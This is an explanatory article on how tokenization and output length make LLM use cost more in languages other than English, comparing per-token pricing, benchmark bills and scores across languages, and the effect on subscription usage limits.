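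Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but 3.2 times as much for the English stories and 3.5 times as much for the French ones, because its tokenizer splits the same text into more tokens.

The choice of model affects the bill far more than the language does. A French publisher pays between 31% and 55% more than an English one using the same model, but Fable 5.2 costs more than 50 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro for the same French text. Switching to the cheaper model saves money only if it does the job well enough.

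### Output length and answer quality

Most price comparisons multiply a token premium by a list price, as the table above does. This assumes a model does the same amount of work in every language and does it equally well. Hakimov and colleagues instead measured the cost of complete tasks. They had nine models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages and recorded the tokens used and the results. In one game, for example, a model has to describe a word without using certain other words. The score, out of 100, combines how often a model finished the games with how well it played.

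| | GPT-5.4: cost | Score | Claude Opus 4.8: cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | $24.70 | 91.8 | $30.60 | 84.4 |
| Chinese | $26.10 | 91.3 | $26.20 | 73.9 |
| Finnish | $30.20 | 93.6 | $41.40 | 79.6 |
| Latvian | $32.10 | 91.8 | $40.10 | 79.9 |
| Lithuanian | $53.60 | 77.9 | $85.30 | 74.1 |
| Irish | $53.80 | 84.9 | $82.50 | 76.3 |

Across all the models, the median cost for languages other than English was 31% higher than for English, and the median score was 10% lower. That makes the cost per point about 46% higher (1.31 / 0.90), though this is a rough estimate because the two medians may come from different languages.

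Hakimov and colleagues say that Finnish speakers pay roughly twice as much as English speakers because Finnish has about twice as many tokens per word. But their own bills were only 22% higher for Finnish with GPT-5.4 and 35% higher with Opus 4.8, so tokens per word overstates the cost, as it does for Amharic.

Tokenization doesn't fully explain the cost differences between other languages. Latvian and Lithuanian both have about 2.6 to 3.1 tokens per word, but Lithuanian cost 67% more with GPT-5.4 and over twice as much with Opus 4.8. The models probably wrote longer messages or needed more turns in Lithuanian. Problems in the translated game instructions could be one reason, since native speakers checked only six of the languages, not including Lithuanian.

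DeepSeek V4 Pro's tokenizer needs only 5% fewer tokens for Chinese news than for English news, but the model's Chinese games cost 78% less than its English ones, with a similar score. The Chinese set leaves out one game that doesn't work in Chinese, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the model probably wrote much less in Chinese.

A low bill can also be a sign of failure, because a model that breaks the rules early ends the game and uses fewer tokens. Hakimov and colleagues therefore advise reading the costs together with the share of games completed. They ran each language only once per model, so small differences mean little.

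### Subscriptions

Many chatbot users aren't billed by the token, because they use a free version or pay a fixed monthly fee. If their language needs more tokens for the same text, they can only notice it as slower answers, less room for earlier conversation or an earlier usage limit.

The effect on usage limits depends on whether the company counts tokens or messages. If a plan allowed a million tokens a month and Hindi took 1.61 times as many tokens as English, a Hindi speaker would reach the limit with text that would take about 620,000 tokens in English, and would in effect pay 61% more for the same use. If the plan allowed a fixed number of messages, Hindi and English speakers would get the same number for the same fee, and the company would pay for the extra tokens.
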